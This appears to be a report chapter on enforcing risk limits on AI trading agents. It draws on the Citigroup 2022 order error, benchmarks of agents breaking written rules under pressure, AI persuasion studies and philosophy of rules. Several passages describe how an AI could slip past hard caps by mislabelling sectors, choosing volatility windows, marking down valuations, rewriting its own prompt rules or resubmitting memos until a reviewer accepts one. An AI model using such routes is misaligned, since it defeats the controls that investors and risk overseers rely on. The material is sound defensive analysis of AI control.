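- a maximum for all open positions together
- a maximum for related contracts on the same event
- a stop-loss, which closes a position once its loss exceeds a fixed fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions once the portfolio has fallen too far from its peak

The drawdown halt uses the formula (peak value − current value) ÷ peak value, so a fund that has fallen from a peak of $100 million to $85 million has a drawdown of 15%. None of the five constraints depends on the model's rationale for a trade. When the code rejects an order, it records which constraint the order violated, so an auditor can check the rejection against that constraint.

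An AI can still get past a hard limit if it supplies some of the inputs to the check. Suppose a fund with a 30% sector cap has 28% in technology, and the AI recommends putting another 5% into a company that rents out data centres. If the AI labels it a technology company, the check blocks the order because the total would reach 33%, but the order passes if the AI labels it a property company. The property label may even be defensible, which makes the problem harder to spot.

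Risk estimates leave more room for discretion. A portfolio might pass a 15% volatility ceiling if its volatility is measured over two calm years, at 14%, but fail if it is measured over five years that include a crash, at 19%. An AI that chooses the period can therefore determine whether the portfolio passes. Valuations of unlisted assets leave similar room. In a $100 million portfolio with a 10% cap, lowering the valuation of an existing stake from $9 million to $6 million would allow almost $4 million of new purchases instead of $1 million.

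An AI might also write the limits. Xia and colleagues note that some prototypes use language models to translate written policies into constraints that software can enforce. They say this makes the control layer less predictable, since a model may translate the same sentence differently each time. A sensible precaution is to translate the mandate once, have the risk function check the resulting code, and then prevent the AI from changing it.

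Sector labels and prices should likewise come from a source the AI cannot edit, such as an index provider or the custodian bank. The check also needs a rule for missing data. Blocking the order is the safe choice, although it will sometimes delay a harmless trade.

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Missing data contributed to an expensive failure at Citigroup's London trading firm. The case is an unusually well-documented example of how hard and soft limits work in practice, though it involved a human trader and no language model.

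On 2 May 2022, a trader wanted to hedge by selling a $58 million basket of European shares. The order system had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. According to the PRA, the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system built a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

The trader then looked at a field that multiplies the number of units by a reference price. The outside data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead and the field displayed −58 million. The trader took this for the intended size and continued, although other fields on the screen displayed the true value.

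At 08:56 a window opened with 711 warnings, of which 65 were hard blocks and the rest soft. It displayed 18 lines at a time. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in British markets, also investigated, and the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) lists the main thresholds:

| What the block measured | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the order in each stock | $2 billion | Hard |
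| Number of shares in each order | 200 million | Hard |
| Value of the order in each stock | $50 million | Soft |
| Order as a share of the stock's average daily trading | 30% | Soft |
| Value of the whole basket | $100 million | Soft |

The window had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader clicked the override without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. But they applied to each stock separately, so a basket of 349 orders just under $2 billion each, almost $700 billion in total, would have passed the hard block on value.

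The soft block on the whole basket triggered, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and showed no figure because the data feed was down. A second window then showed the remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Seven more orders dropped out, and the remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that sells in small pieces over the day. Controls inside the algorithm suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. One control paused trading in a stock once its price had moved 15%. Staff had raised that threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020, and nobody had reviewed it since.

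The people monitoring the system did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The trader noticed the mistake on a risk screen at 09:07 and cancelled the remaining orders at 09:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. Both regulators concluded that such a block would have stopped the whole order. Citigroup added one in London eleven days later, set at $4 billion, and cut the hard block for each stock to $250 million. The lower limit per stock would not have been enough alone, because 349 orders of $250 million still total about $87 billion.

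The PRA fined the firm £33.88 million and the FCA fined it £27.77 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's case covered four years of weak controls. One of the rules the PRA relied on requires trading systems to have appropriate limits but does not set the figures. The firm could therefore choose the figure for its basket limit, but it was penalised for having no effective limit.

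The PRA's investigation also turned up limits that were hard only on paper. On another Citigroup system, traders changed the maximum size of automated quotes about 985 times in just over a year without the required approval, and 31 of those changes raised it. The traders didn't know they needed approval. A block that nobody can click through is still soft for anyone who can change its threshold. Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary on the case, therefore recommends using system permissions to stop the business side from relaxing limits on its own. (Who should be able to grant exceptions is a separate question.)

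In a third system, a software change in January 2021 accidentally switched off a control on duplicate orders. Nobody noticed until May, when the system generated more than a million orders for one stock in about half an hour.

An AI agent with access to the same order screen could also click "Override soft warnings". Requiring a written reason would not help much, because language models are good at writing convincing reasons.

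### Rules written in a prompt

Developers often give an AI agent its limits in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each task. A prompt can tell the model never to exceed a 10% concentration cap. The model processes that instruction along with the rest of its input, including its own analysis, when it writes an allocation. The instruction makes a compliant allocation more likely, but an 18% position still goes through unless separate code checks the weights afterwards.

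In *EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026), an agent divides money among 15 large American companies and cash. After every five trading days, the agent's language model, in a separate call, reviews the results and rewrites the agent's prompt. One rewritten prompt, from a test on January 2025 data, has a section headed "HARD RULES YOU MUST FOLLOW (non-negotiable)" that caps each company at 15% of the portfolio and the three largest holdings together at 40%.

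These rules are only instructions, despite the heading. The experiment's formal constraints require only that no weight is negative and that the weights sum to 1, so a portfolio with 18% in one company is valid. The model that rewrites the prompt may also drop the rules, since its instructions are to "update whatever you think should change". In a test on September 2025 data, under a different prompt, the agent put 19.54% into the bank JPMorgan. January's 15% cap did not apply there, so this was not a breach, but it means the cap was never a limit on the whole system. Kim and colleagues did not count how often the agent broke its own caps.

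The agent can also relax some of its own limits by writing a justification. The January prompt allows cash to leave its range of 3% to 15% if the agent provides "explicit numeric justification in the reasoning". Another prompt, written for a different model, lets the agent apply a rule when a figure narrowly misses the threshold, provided it gives a compelling reason. The conventional trading strategies in the same experiment had a firmer limit, because a fixed formula gave each company at most one-fifteenth of the portfolio.

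In several recent tests, some models broke written rules far more often than others. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) gave 12 models realistic work tasks. On average they broke 4.7% of rules that the user stated directly and 32.2% of rules that appeared in documents. Six of the models broke 50% to 66% of the rules in documents, while the other six broke 0.5% to 6.2%. The two averages rose to 8.5% and 43.6% when the set-up made the agents more persistent. A risk mandate is a document, so the figures for documents are probably more relevant to a fund that only gives its AI the mandate to read.

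*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models on simulated economic tasks whose rules included numerical limits. GLM-5 broke the rules in 2.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 3.5%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model, broke them in 54.6%. In Kukreja and colleagues' portfolio tests, first drafts broke the caps even more often.

Labelling a rule as hard does not guarantee compliance. *BMMS* (2026) tested models on rules that their developers' published specifications mark as hard constraints. Anthropic's Haiku broke the rules in 0 of 88 attempts, Anthropic's Sonnet in 3 of 87, and OpenAI's much older GPT-4o in 58 of 160. Even Haiku's result is statistically compatible with a true breach rate of about 3%, whereas a pre-trade check that works correctly blocks every breach.

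Pressure to meet a target greatly affects whether an AI keeps to a constraint. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave 12 models performance targets that conflicted with ethical, legal or safety rules. Violation rates ranged from 0% to 62.8%, and most models were at or above 25%. An AI that seeks high returns under a concentration cap faces a similar conflict whenever its best idea calls for a larger position than the cap allows.

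*Concordat* (2026) compared a written rule with enforcement by software. The rule required agents to get a customer's explicit agreement before changing anything. Under pressure, agents with only the written rule broke it in 29 of 128 runs with Haiku and in 13 of 50 tasks with GPT-4.1. When software withheld the tools for making changes until the customer had agreed, the agents made no unconfirmed changes. Agents with only the written rule also followed it when customers were cooperative, so a trial with only such customers would not have revealed the difference.

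Checking only the final results can also miss a violation. In one batch of those runs, 13 tasks involved an unconfirmed change, and 8 of them still received full marks because the database ended up in the expected state. A fund could make the same mistake if it judged its AI by returns, because a breach of the cap that happened to make money would look like good performance.

Most research prototypes of trading agents lack an external check. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated 15 academic designs and audited the code of seven. None of the seven enforced a loss limit outside the language model, and none of the 15 papers described a way to halt trading without going through the model. These are academic projects, so they are weak evidence of what banks do, but firms that build on the published code would have to add the limits themselves.

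A limit in code has no effect if the code never runs. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined the safeguards of options-trading agents, looking for a control outside the model that applies to every order and that the agent cannot clear. One agent was advertised as having limits on order value and quantity, and its code contained them. But neither of the routines that validate option orders called those limits, so nothing capped the size of an option order. An oversized test order could have revealed the gap.

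## Should a limit ignore a good argument?

A pre-trade check that ignores the memo will block the $18 million purchase even if the memo is right. The case for accepting that cost rests on four claims:

1. An AI can make a wrong recommendation sound right.
2. Reviewers, human or machine, are worse than they think at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.
3. Losses from a concentrated position are large and hard to reverse.
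4. The gain a fund gives up by keeping to its cap is smaller.

If all four claims are true, a fund will usually do better by refusing every breach than by judging each one on its merits. The claim about reviewers matters most, because a good enough reviewer would make a flat refusal unnecessary.

### Persuasion without accuracy

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of AI persuasion so far. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

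The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Further coaching, in which debaters practised against the AI, narrowed the gap but did not close it.

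In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

An AI can persuade people with true claims, so the results on accuracy are more relevant to a fund than the size of the AI's lead. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. People were barely more likely to feel lied to when a larger share of a persuader's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05).

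An investment committee should be harder to sway than these participants, who were members of the public with little or nothing at stake. A committee has more time, relevant expertise and access to the company's accounts. Knowledge helped only modestly in the experiments, where the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The donation test is a little closer to investing because money changed hands, but people's willingness to give away part of a £1 bonus is weak evidence of how they would commit $18 million.

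The reason for the AI's lead probably applies to investment memos better than the size of the lead does. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI that writes investment memos can add a scenario or answer an objection in seconds, much faster than a committee can check it. A fund could limit the length of memos, though even the restricted AI was as persuasive as the best humans in the study.

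The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 at a follow-up five to ten months later. That doesn't help a fund that trades the same day, and the follow-up doesn't show whether waiting a day or a week would help.

### Whether reviewers can tell the difference

A fund might use a second AI to review the first one's memos. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They gave 14 models questions about images, such as medical scans and charts, each with a proposed answer to accept or reject. They kept the image, question and answer the same with and without a plausible explanation, which isolated the effect of the explanation.

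The models rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average when given no explanation, but only 29.7% when given a plain one. They also rejected fewer right answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. The explanations made the models more likely to accept an answer, whether right or wrong, without clearly changing how well they told the two apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a fund that tracked only its reviewer's accuracy could miss the change.

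Confident verdicts changed too. Among wrong answers that a model had called "definitely incorrect", it accepted 36% to 39% once they came with a plausible explanation. With an empty explanation that offered no support for the answer, it accepted 10%. This is the best evidence here that reviewers overrate their own judgement, though it comes from models and not people. (How well people review AI recommendations is a matter for the discussion of human approval.)

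Deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better than plain explanations, so removing sales language from memos would probably not help much. Telling the models to be cautious, or having them solve the problem first, helped only to a limited extent that varied by model. An earlier test on text, *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), found that persuasive wording led all 14 of its model judges to inflate the scores of wrong maths solutions.

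But not every model has this weakness. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna also improved, from 28.1% to 38.5%. Many of the other models were small, and the small ones tended to be swayed most. Newer models may do even better.

Investment review also differs from judging images. A reviewer can compare a memo's figures with the company's accounts, which should expose some errors. A forecast is harder to check because the outcome isn't known on the day of the trade. The memo on the 18% purchase could have accurate figures and still be wrong about the company's future.

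### What the fund could lose or give up

The evidence for the third claim is mostly arithmetic. A holding that loses 75% of its value has to quadruple to recover, and one in a company that fails may never recover. Large positions are also slow to sell, and selling them quickly pushes the price down. If the memo later looks right, a fund that kept to its cap can still ask the committee for a higher one, although it may have to pay more for the shares. It cannot undo the loss if it exceeds the cap and the company fails.

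The loss matters less to an investor with money in many funds. Suppose a pension scheme divides its money equally among 20 managers. If one of them loses 12%, the scheme loses only 0.6%, so it may want the managers to concentrate on their few best ideas. That works as long as the managers choose different companies. If all 20 rely on similar AI models and put 18% into the same company, the scheme also has 18% in that company.

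The fourth claim, that the forgone gain is smaller, is not always true. A share can lose at most 100% of its value but can gain much more. If the company's shares rose tenfold, the extra $8 million would gain $72 million. But the fund can still buy $10 million of the shares under the cap. If the cap only blocks new purchases, the fund can keep those shares as they rise and would gain $90 million.

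More generally, the cost of a constraint depends on the quality of the forecasts. Clarke, de Silva and Thorley (2002), in *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, analysed how constraints stop managers from fully using their forecasts. Their approach leads to this formula:

expected extra return = TC × IC × √N × active risk

IC is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the results, and N is the number of independent forecasts a year. Active risk is how far the fund's return typically differs from its benchmark's. TC, the transfer coefficient, is the correlation between the risk-adjusted forecasts and the positions the fund takes. It equals 1 if nothing constrains the manager.

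Suppose IC is 0.05, N is 100 and active risk is 4%. Without constraints, the expected extra return is 0.05 × √100 × 4%, or 2% a year. If constraints reduce TC to 0.7, that return falls to 1.4%, which costs a $100 million fund an expected $600,000 a year. If IC is zero, the constraints don't reduce expected return. So a committee can't work out the cost of its cap without estimating the AI's skill, and the memo is poor evidence of that skill.

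Institutional Investor's *The Cost of Constraint* reports that two of the three researchers ran an investment firm. They may have had a commercial interest in looser constraints. The formula doesn't depend on their interests, but it assumes that forecasting skill and risk are known, when in practice a fund has to estimate both.

Even a badly chosen constraint can be useful when a portfolio is based on inaccurate estimates. Jagannathan and Ma (2003), in *Risk Reduction in Large Portfolios*, studied portfolios designed to minimize volatility. They explained why banning negative weights (bets that a price will fall) can reduce risk "even when the constraints are wrong", that is, when the true best portfolio would include some negative weights. Extreme weights often result from estimation errors, and the constraint limits the damage from those errors.

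Upper limits on weights work in a similar way. In *A Note on "Risk reduction in large portfolios"*, Jagannathan, Ma and Zhang restate the result that a portfolio with such limits is the same as one without them that uses different risk estimates.

Suppose a fund can hold two assets whose returns are independent, with estimated volatilities of 10% for A and 20% for B. The lowest-risk mix has 80% in A. Capping A at 60% has the same effect on the mix as raising A's estimated volatility to 17.3% and assuming its returns are positively correlated with B's. The table shows the portfolio's actual volatility.

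| A's true volatility | With 80% in A | With A capped at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as estimated | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| 20%, twice the estimate | 16.5% | 14.4% |

The cap adds 1.1 percentage points of volatility if the estimate is right and removes 2.1 if it is wrong. In a related result, *Risk Parity and Beyond* (2014) reports that setting targets for the number of independent sources of risk in a portfolio improved risk-adjusted returns on data not used to build the portfolios.

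These findings concern errors in estimating risk, but the AI's memo mainly forecasts return. Return forecasts also contain errors, and an AI that compares hundreds of companies will tend to recommend the ones it has overestimated. If its errors vary as much as the true differences between companies, about half of an unusually high forecast will be error on average. Requests to exceed the cap are therefore likely to be less reliable than the AI's ordinary forecasts.

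### When a breach pays

Suppose the AI proposes a larger purchase that would put $26 million into one company, $16 million above the cap. If the memo is right, the shares rise by 25% and the excess gains $4 million, or 4% of the fund. If it is wrong, they fall by 75% and the excess loses $12 million, or 12% of the fund. For simplicity, assume the excess would otherwise sit in cash and earn nothing.

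If p is the probability that the memo is right, the breach has a positive expected return when

4p > 12(1 − p), which means p > 75%.

Compounding raises the threshold slightly, because three gains of 4% and one loss of 12% leave the fund down about 1%. For the original 18% purchase, the threshold is 67%, because the excess is only $8 million, which gains 4% of the fund if the shares rise by half and loses 8% if the company fails.

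Suppose half of all such memos are right. Out of every 100, a reviewer who accepts 90% of the right memos and 60% of the wrong ones will accept 45 right and 30 wrong. Only 60% of the accepted memos are right, so the fund does better with a flat rule. If the reviewer instead accepts only 10% of the wrong memos, 45 of the 50 accepted memos, or 90%, are right, and the fund does better with the reviewer.

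The table adds results from Cai and colleagues to these two invented reviewers. It assumes that the models would judge memos as well as they judged images with plain explanations, which nobody has tested.

| Reviewer | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Accepted ones that are right | Average result per accepted breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily swayed | 90% | 60% | 60% | −2.40% of the fund |
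| Sceptical | 90% | 10% | 90% | +2.40% |
| Average of 14 models | 87% | 70% | 55% | −3.13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 32% | 73% | −0.25% |

If half of the memos are right, a reviewer must accept right memos at least three times as often as wrong ones to justify replacing the flat rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models on this measure, falls just short. A modest improvement would take it past that threshold, so an argument for the flat rule may not hold for long if it is based only on how easily models are swayed.

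The result also depends on how often the AI is right. If 70% of its memos are right, even the easily swayed reviewer reaches 78% and beats the flat rule. If only 20% are right, the sceptical reviewer reaches 69% and does worse than the rule. A fund rarely knows how often the AI is right when it asks to breach a limit, and the AI's record on ordinary recommendations probably overstates that rate.

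The reviewer's skill is equally hard to measure. A reviewer who has accepted two of 20 wrong memos has an observed error rate of 10%, but that result is statistically compatible with any true rate from about 1% to 32%, a range that includes this example's break-even rate of 30%. Luck can also hide mistakes, and a fund with only a few requests a year could take a long time to gather enough evidence to trust its reviewer.

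A good reviewer also becomes less reliable when the AI can rewrite a rejected memo and submit it again. If the sceptical reviewer has an independent 10% chance of accepting a wrong memo each time, the chance of acceptance within five attempts is 41%. Nearly all right memos would also pass by then, but the share of accepted memos that are right would fall from 90% to 71%. Training an AI to win approvals may cause the same problem, even if nobody intends to deceive the committee.

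For most funds, these uncertainties favour the flat rule as a starting point. But compared with the truly sceptical reviewer, the rule gives up an average of 1.2% of the fund for every memo submitted. A fund that has measured its reviewer well on memos like these has good reason to stop using a flat rule.

### Rules and the reasons they exclude

The calculation supports the cap as a policy, but it doesn't settle what a manager should do when convinced that the cap is wrong in a particular case. Philosophers of law have argued about this question for decades.

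Joseph Raz, whose work started much of the debate, held that some rules exclude reasons instead of outweighing them. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. One of Raz's examples, quoted in Himma's *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (2024), concerns an investment. Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated offer, but after a hard day she is too tired and upset to trust her judgement. She turns the offer down without concluding that it is a bad one.

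A committee reading a persuasive memo is in a similar position if it has good evidence that it judges such memos badly. It can refuse to breach the limit without finding a mistake in the memo. The analogy is imperfect because Ann knows she is tired, whereas a misled committee usually feels well informed.

*The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains Raz's view that some obligations are "protected reasons", which have two parts. If the cap is one of these, the mandate gives the manager an ordinary reason to hold no more than 10% and also a reason not to act on forecasts that favour holding more. A higher forecast therefore doesn't change what the manager should do, whereas under the penalty described earlier, a high enough forecast always justifies holding more.

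Adams, in *In defense of exclusionary reasons*, compares this with the American rule on illegally obtained evidence. A court may disregard a confession because of how the police got it, even if the confession is reliable. In the same way, a fund can exclude the memo from this decision without claiming that it is weak. Courts that exclude sound evidence sometimes reach the wrong verdict, and a fund that applies the cap despite a sound memo can likewise make the wrong decision.

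People can still think about a reason that a rule excludes. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, argues that a good rule bars people from reopening the question it has settled but leaves them free to think about the considerations behind it. A fund's staff can therefore read the memo, use it to decide whether the company deserves the full 10%, and bring it up when the committee next reviews the mandate, but they can't use it to exceed the cap today.

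Himma thinks exclusionary reasons are unnecessary, because Ann can reach the same answer by weighing the ordinary reasons for and against making a complicated decision while tired. That seems right about the fund too, since the 75% calculation is an ordinary reason for a cap. Himma also doubts that self-interest could ever require someone to act against the balance of their own interests. But a fund manager usually invests other people's money, and those people agreed to a 10% cap. The manager has a reason to honour that agreement even when breaking it looks profitable.

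In *Playing by the Rules*, Frederick Schauer (1991) treats rules as generalisations that people apply even in cases the generalisation doesn't fit. As DeCew explains in a review of the book, such rules can cover too much or too little. A minimum drinking age of 21, for instance, still lets some irresponsible adults drink. A 10% cap likewise allows some terrible purchases at 9% and blocks some excellent ones at 18%.

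Following a rule can seem irrational when it gives the wrong result. The cap exists to protect investors, so if exceeding it would serve them better, keeping to it appears to defeat its purpose.

One reply is that a manager who is allowed to break the rule when it is wrong will in practice break it whenever they are convinced that it is wrong. The easily swayed reviewer is convinced by 75 memos out of 100 and is mistaken about 30 of them. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* distinguishes a "serious" rule, which pre-empts further consideration, from a rule of thumb, which is only advice. A cap that the manager can override whenever they disagree with it is a rule of thumb, and it can't prevent the manager's own errors.

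That reply explains why a fund should adopt a serious rule, but not why a manager who really does know better should obey it. Software makes this gap less important, because once the committee has installed a pre-trade check, the fund no longer depends on the manager's willingness to comply when tempted. Moore (2023), in *Requiem for a Concept*, mentions Ulysses, who planned ahead because he knew he would judge better before he heard the Sirens than while he was listening to them.

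But Moore, a critic of Raz, suggests that an earlier decision may only be evidence of what is best, worth following when people made it under better conditions. The committee was calmer when it set the cap, but it knew nothing about this company. If a later reviewer is well informed and demonstrably hard to mislead, there is less reason to follow the earlier decision.

Raz's theory can even support deferring to the AI. He originally held that advice from a friend who knows the stock market well is an exclusionary reason, although Moore notes that Raz apparently changed his mind later. Raz also held that an authority is legitimate when following it works better than relying on one's own judgement. By that test, a fund should defer to an AI if following its recommendations reliably works better than following either the cap or the committee. The philosophical case for the cap therefore depends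 on evidence about who makes better decisions.

Schauer also describes rules as a way to allocate power between decision-makers, which supports the cap even when the evidence is mixed. The mandate gives the committee the power to decide how large a single bet may be, and the committee keeps that power even if an AI convinces the portfolio manager that a larger bet is justified.

Some arguments do deserve an answer before the trade. Suppose the check counts one $3 million stake twice, and the AI points this out. The risk function can use the custodian's records to confirm the error, then correct the data, without judging the company's prospects. The AI is arguing about whether the purchase breaks the cap, not whether breaking it would be profitable.

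### Very large companies and forced selling

A large holding is not always an unusual bet like the one in the 75% example. A few technology companies now make up a large part of the main American share indices, and a capped fund may have to hold proportionally less of them than the indices do.

Suppose one company makes up 12% of the index and the fund holds the maximum it is allowed, 10%. If the company's shares double and everything else stays flat, the index gains 12% and the fund gains 10%. The manager falls behind the index without having decided to bet against the company. The EU's 40% limit on the combined total of holdings above 5% can bind even sooner. The European Commission's proposal to raise the cap for more index-related funds would ease this pressure.

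A fund could instead cap how far a holding exceeds the company's weight in the index. That removes the forced bet against large companies, but lets the fund's exposure to one company grow as the index becomes more concentrated. The relative cap better suits investors who mainly want to keep up with the index. Those who want to survive one company's collapse need an absolute cap as well, and should expect the fund to lag when the largest companies do well.

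Caps can also cause trouble when many funds have the same one, because they may all have to sell the same shares at once. Suppose 50 funds worth $100 million each have a 10% cap and hold $10 million of the same company. If everything else they own halves in value, that holding rises to 18.2% of each fund. To return to 10%, each would have to sell $4.5 million of the shares, or $225 million in total. If $30 million of the shares normally trade each day, that equals 7.5 days of trading. The sales would push down the price of one of the few assets that had held its value.

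This problem comes from requiring funds to sell quickly after a passive breach, not from refusing new purchases. Where a mandate sets a deadline for selling, extending it during a market-wide fall would reduce the pressure but would leave the fund exposed for longer.

A shared cap can slow a price rise. If the company's shares gain 20% and nothing else changes, each fund would have to sell about $1.8 million of them to return to 10%. The cap also limits how much the funds buy. If all 50 used the same AI and followed its 18% recommendation, they would hold $900 million of the shares instead of $500 million, and would have far more to sell if the AI later advised selling.

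## Enforcing limits on a portfolio an AI proposes

Checking the $18 million purchase means comparing one exposure with one cap. Checking a whole portfolio is harder because dozens of weights have to satisfy every limit at once, and lowering one weight to fix a breach means raising another or holding cash. A fund therefore needs a fixed procedure in which it writes the limits as numbers, gets the draft in a form a program can read, calculates the exposures, tests them against the limits, deals with any breach, and keeps a record.

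### Translating the mandate into numbers

Software can't test a sentence such as "the fund will avoid large positions". Someone first has to turn each rule into a typed limit, a record with fixed fields that a program can evaluate. The 10% issuer cap might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | Exposure to one issuer and its group, including derivatives |
| Denominator | Net assets |
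| Comparison | No more than |
| Threshold | 0.10 |
| Exemption | Government debt |
| Data source | Custodian bank |
| If breached | Block the order |

"Typed" means each field accepts only one kind of entry. If the threshold must be a number between 0 and 1, the program refuses an entry of 10, which would have set the cap at 1,000% of the fund. It still accepts plausible mistakes, such as 0.15 for 0.10, or total assets for net assets. The risk function can find those by running the finished limits on portfolios that are already known to pass or fail. Under a 10% cap, a 9.9% holding should pass, but a 10.1% holding should fail, and so should a combined holding of 8% in a company's shares and 3% in its bonds.

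Language models translate mandates fairly well, but not well enough to make those tests unnecessary. *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026) gave AI agents plain-language mandates and asked for the matching settings of a portfolio optimiser. Eight models averaged 0.803 out of 1 unaided, and 0.872 with written guidance and tested scripts. The score is the share of settings that were right, counting a number as right if it was within 20% of the true one. A 10% cap translated as 11.5% would therefore earn full marks, but it would let a $100 million fund put an extra $1.5 million into one company.

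Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPM*, built a test system that converts a mandate into typed limits once, before trading starts, and then enforces them in code. An AI manages a simulated $1 million portfolio of large American companies. The client can choose one of three presets:

| Preset | Largest holding | Maximum number of companies | Minimum cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 5% | 30 | 10% |
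| Balanced | 10% | 20 | None |
| Aggressive | 25% | 10 | Not given |

Clients can also describe themselves in their own words, for example as "a cautious retiree". A language model then fills in the limits and attaches a confidence score. If the score is low or the text contradicts itself, the system flags the mandate and applies the balanced preset.

For a cautious client, that fallback loosens the limits. A balanced portfolio can consist of ten companies at 10% each, whereas a conservative one needs at least 18 companies for the 90% that isn't cash. If one company failed, the client could lose 10% of their money instead of 5%. A client who wanted the aggressive preset and got the balanced one might miss some gains but wouldn't take more risk than they had agreed to. Exposing a client to too much risk is the more serious mistake, so the middle preset is a poor default.

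The fallback makes sense in a benchmark, where every run needs some mandate. A fund should wait for the client or the risk function to confirm the limits. If it has to trade in the meantime, it should use the conservative preset as a whole rather than the lowest number in each column, because a 5% cap per company combined with a maximum of ten companies would leave half the portfolio in cash.

A confidence score also offers limited protection, because a model can be confident in a wrong reading. The trading results from Cai, Guo and colleagues don't establish how often that happens, since those runs used the balanced preset rather than translated text.

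### Reading the draft and calculating exposures

A program can't reliably extract weights from a memo, so the AI has to return them in a fixed structure. Kukreja and colleagues required JSON, a standard text format for labelled data, with one weight per fund and an explanation of at most 120 words. If the program couldn't read an answer, it prompted the model again, for a total of up to three attempts. In the final test, every model produced a readable answer within three attempts.

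Their program also adjusted the answers before testing them, removing negative weights and rescaling the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a draft puts 0.30 in one fund and 0.90 in others, for a total of 1.20. Rescaling turns the 0.30 into 0.25, which just satisfies the 25% cap for a conservative investor. This is convenient in an experiment, but a total of 1.20 could mean that the AI's plan involved borrowing money or that it made an arithmetic error. A fund should reject such a draft, or at least record the original.

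The AI should supply only names and weights. The program then adds existing derivatives, groups related companies and counts the holdings of other funds, using prices and classifications from sources the AI can't edit. The program should ignore any exposure or volatility figure the AI calculated, even if the figure isn't deliberately misleading.

Copying errors are one reason for this. Bek and colleagues worked with 30 companies, whose covariances fill a table of 900 numbers. When a model copied the table into a request to an optimiser, it changed the last few digits of some entries, which changed the best portfolio. They solved this by having the scripts fetch the full table directly, so it never passed through the model.

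### Testing every limit

The program should test every limit and list all the breaches instead of stopping at the first. Otherwise, a repair may fix one breach but create another or leave one in place. For example, moving money from an oversized position in one chip maker to a smaller position in another satisfies the issuer cap but doesn't fix a sector cap that was already breached.

Each test also needs a small tolerance for rounding. In the binary arithmetic most computers use, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a strict test would reject holdings of 10% and 20% in a sector capped at 30%. A tolerance of one-millionth of the fund, or $100 in a $100 million fund, avoids this without permitting a meaningful breach.

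Trades that lead to a portfolio within its limits can still break a limit while they are being carried out. Suppose a fund with a 30% sector cap has 28% in technology, and the AI proposes selling shares in one technology company worth 8% of the fund and buying shares in another worth 10%. Together the trades would bring technology to exactly 30%, which the cap allows. But if the purchase goes through first, technology rises to 38%, and it stays there if the sale then fails. The program therefore has to test each order as well as the final portfolio, or make the purchase wait for the sale.

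Bek and colleagues also tested whether models could check the limits themselves, giving them a portfolio and a mandate and asking which limits the portfolio broke. The average score was 0.597 without tools and 0.775 with the guidance and scripts. The overall verdict counts for 40% of the score and the individual limits for 60%, so these averages aren't pass rates. A model that gives the right verdict but misjudges two limits out of five scores 0.76. Malformed and missing answers also lowered the averages.

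The best models may do better than these averages, and newer ones better still. But comparing an exposure with a cap is arithmetic, which ordinary code does correctly every time if its data are right. A fund gains nothing by having a language model do it, except perhaps as an early warning while the AI is still drafting.

### Rejecting, revising or clipping a draft

When a draft fails, the simplest response is to reject it and keep the current portfolio. Rejection is the best response to a single purchase like the $18 million one, because the fund can carry on without it. It works less well when the AI rebalances a whole portfolio, because one small breach would stop every other trade, including some that reduce risk.

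The fund can instead send the draft back with a list of the breaches, so the AI can choose replacements using what it has learned about the companies. Repeated attempts are less dangerous here than with a reviewer who can be persuaded, because a portfolio that breaks the cap fails no matter how many attempts came before it. The AI could still happen upon a wrong label or price that lets a breach through, so the fund should limit the number of attempts and reject the draft after the last one.

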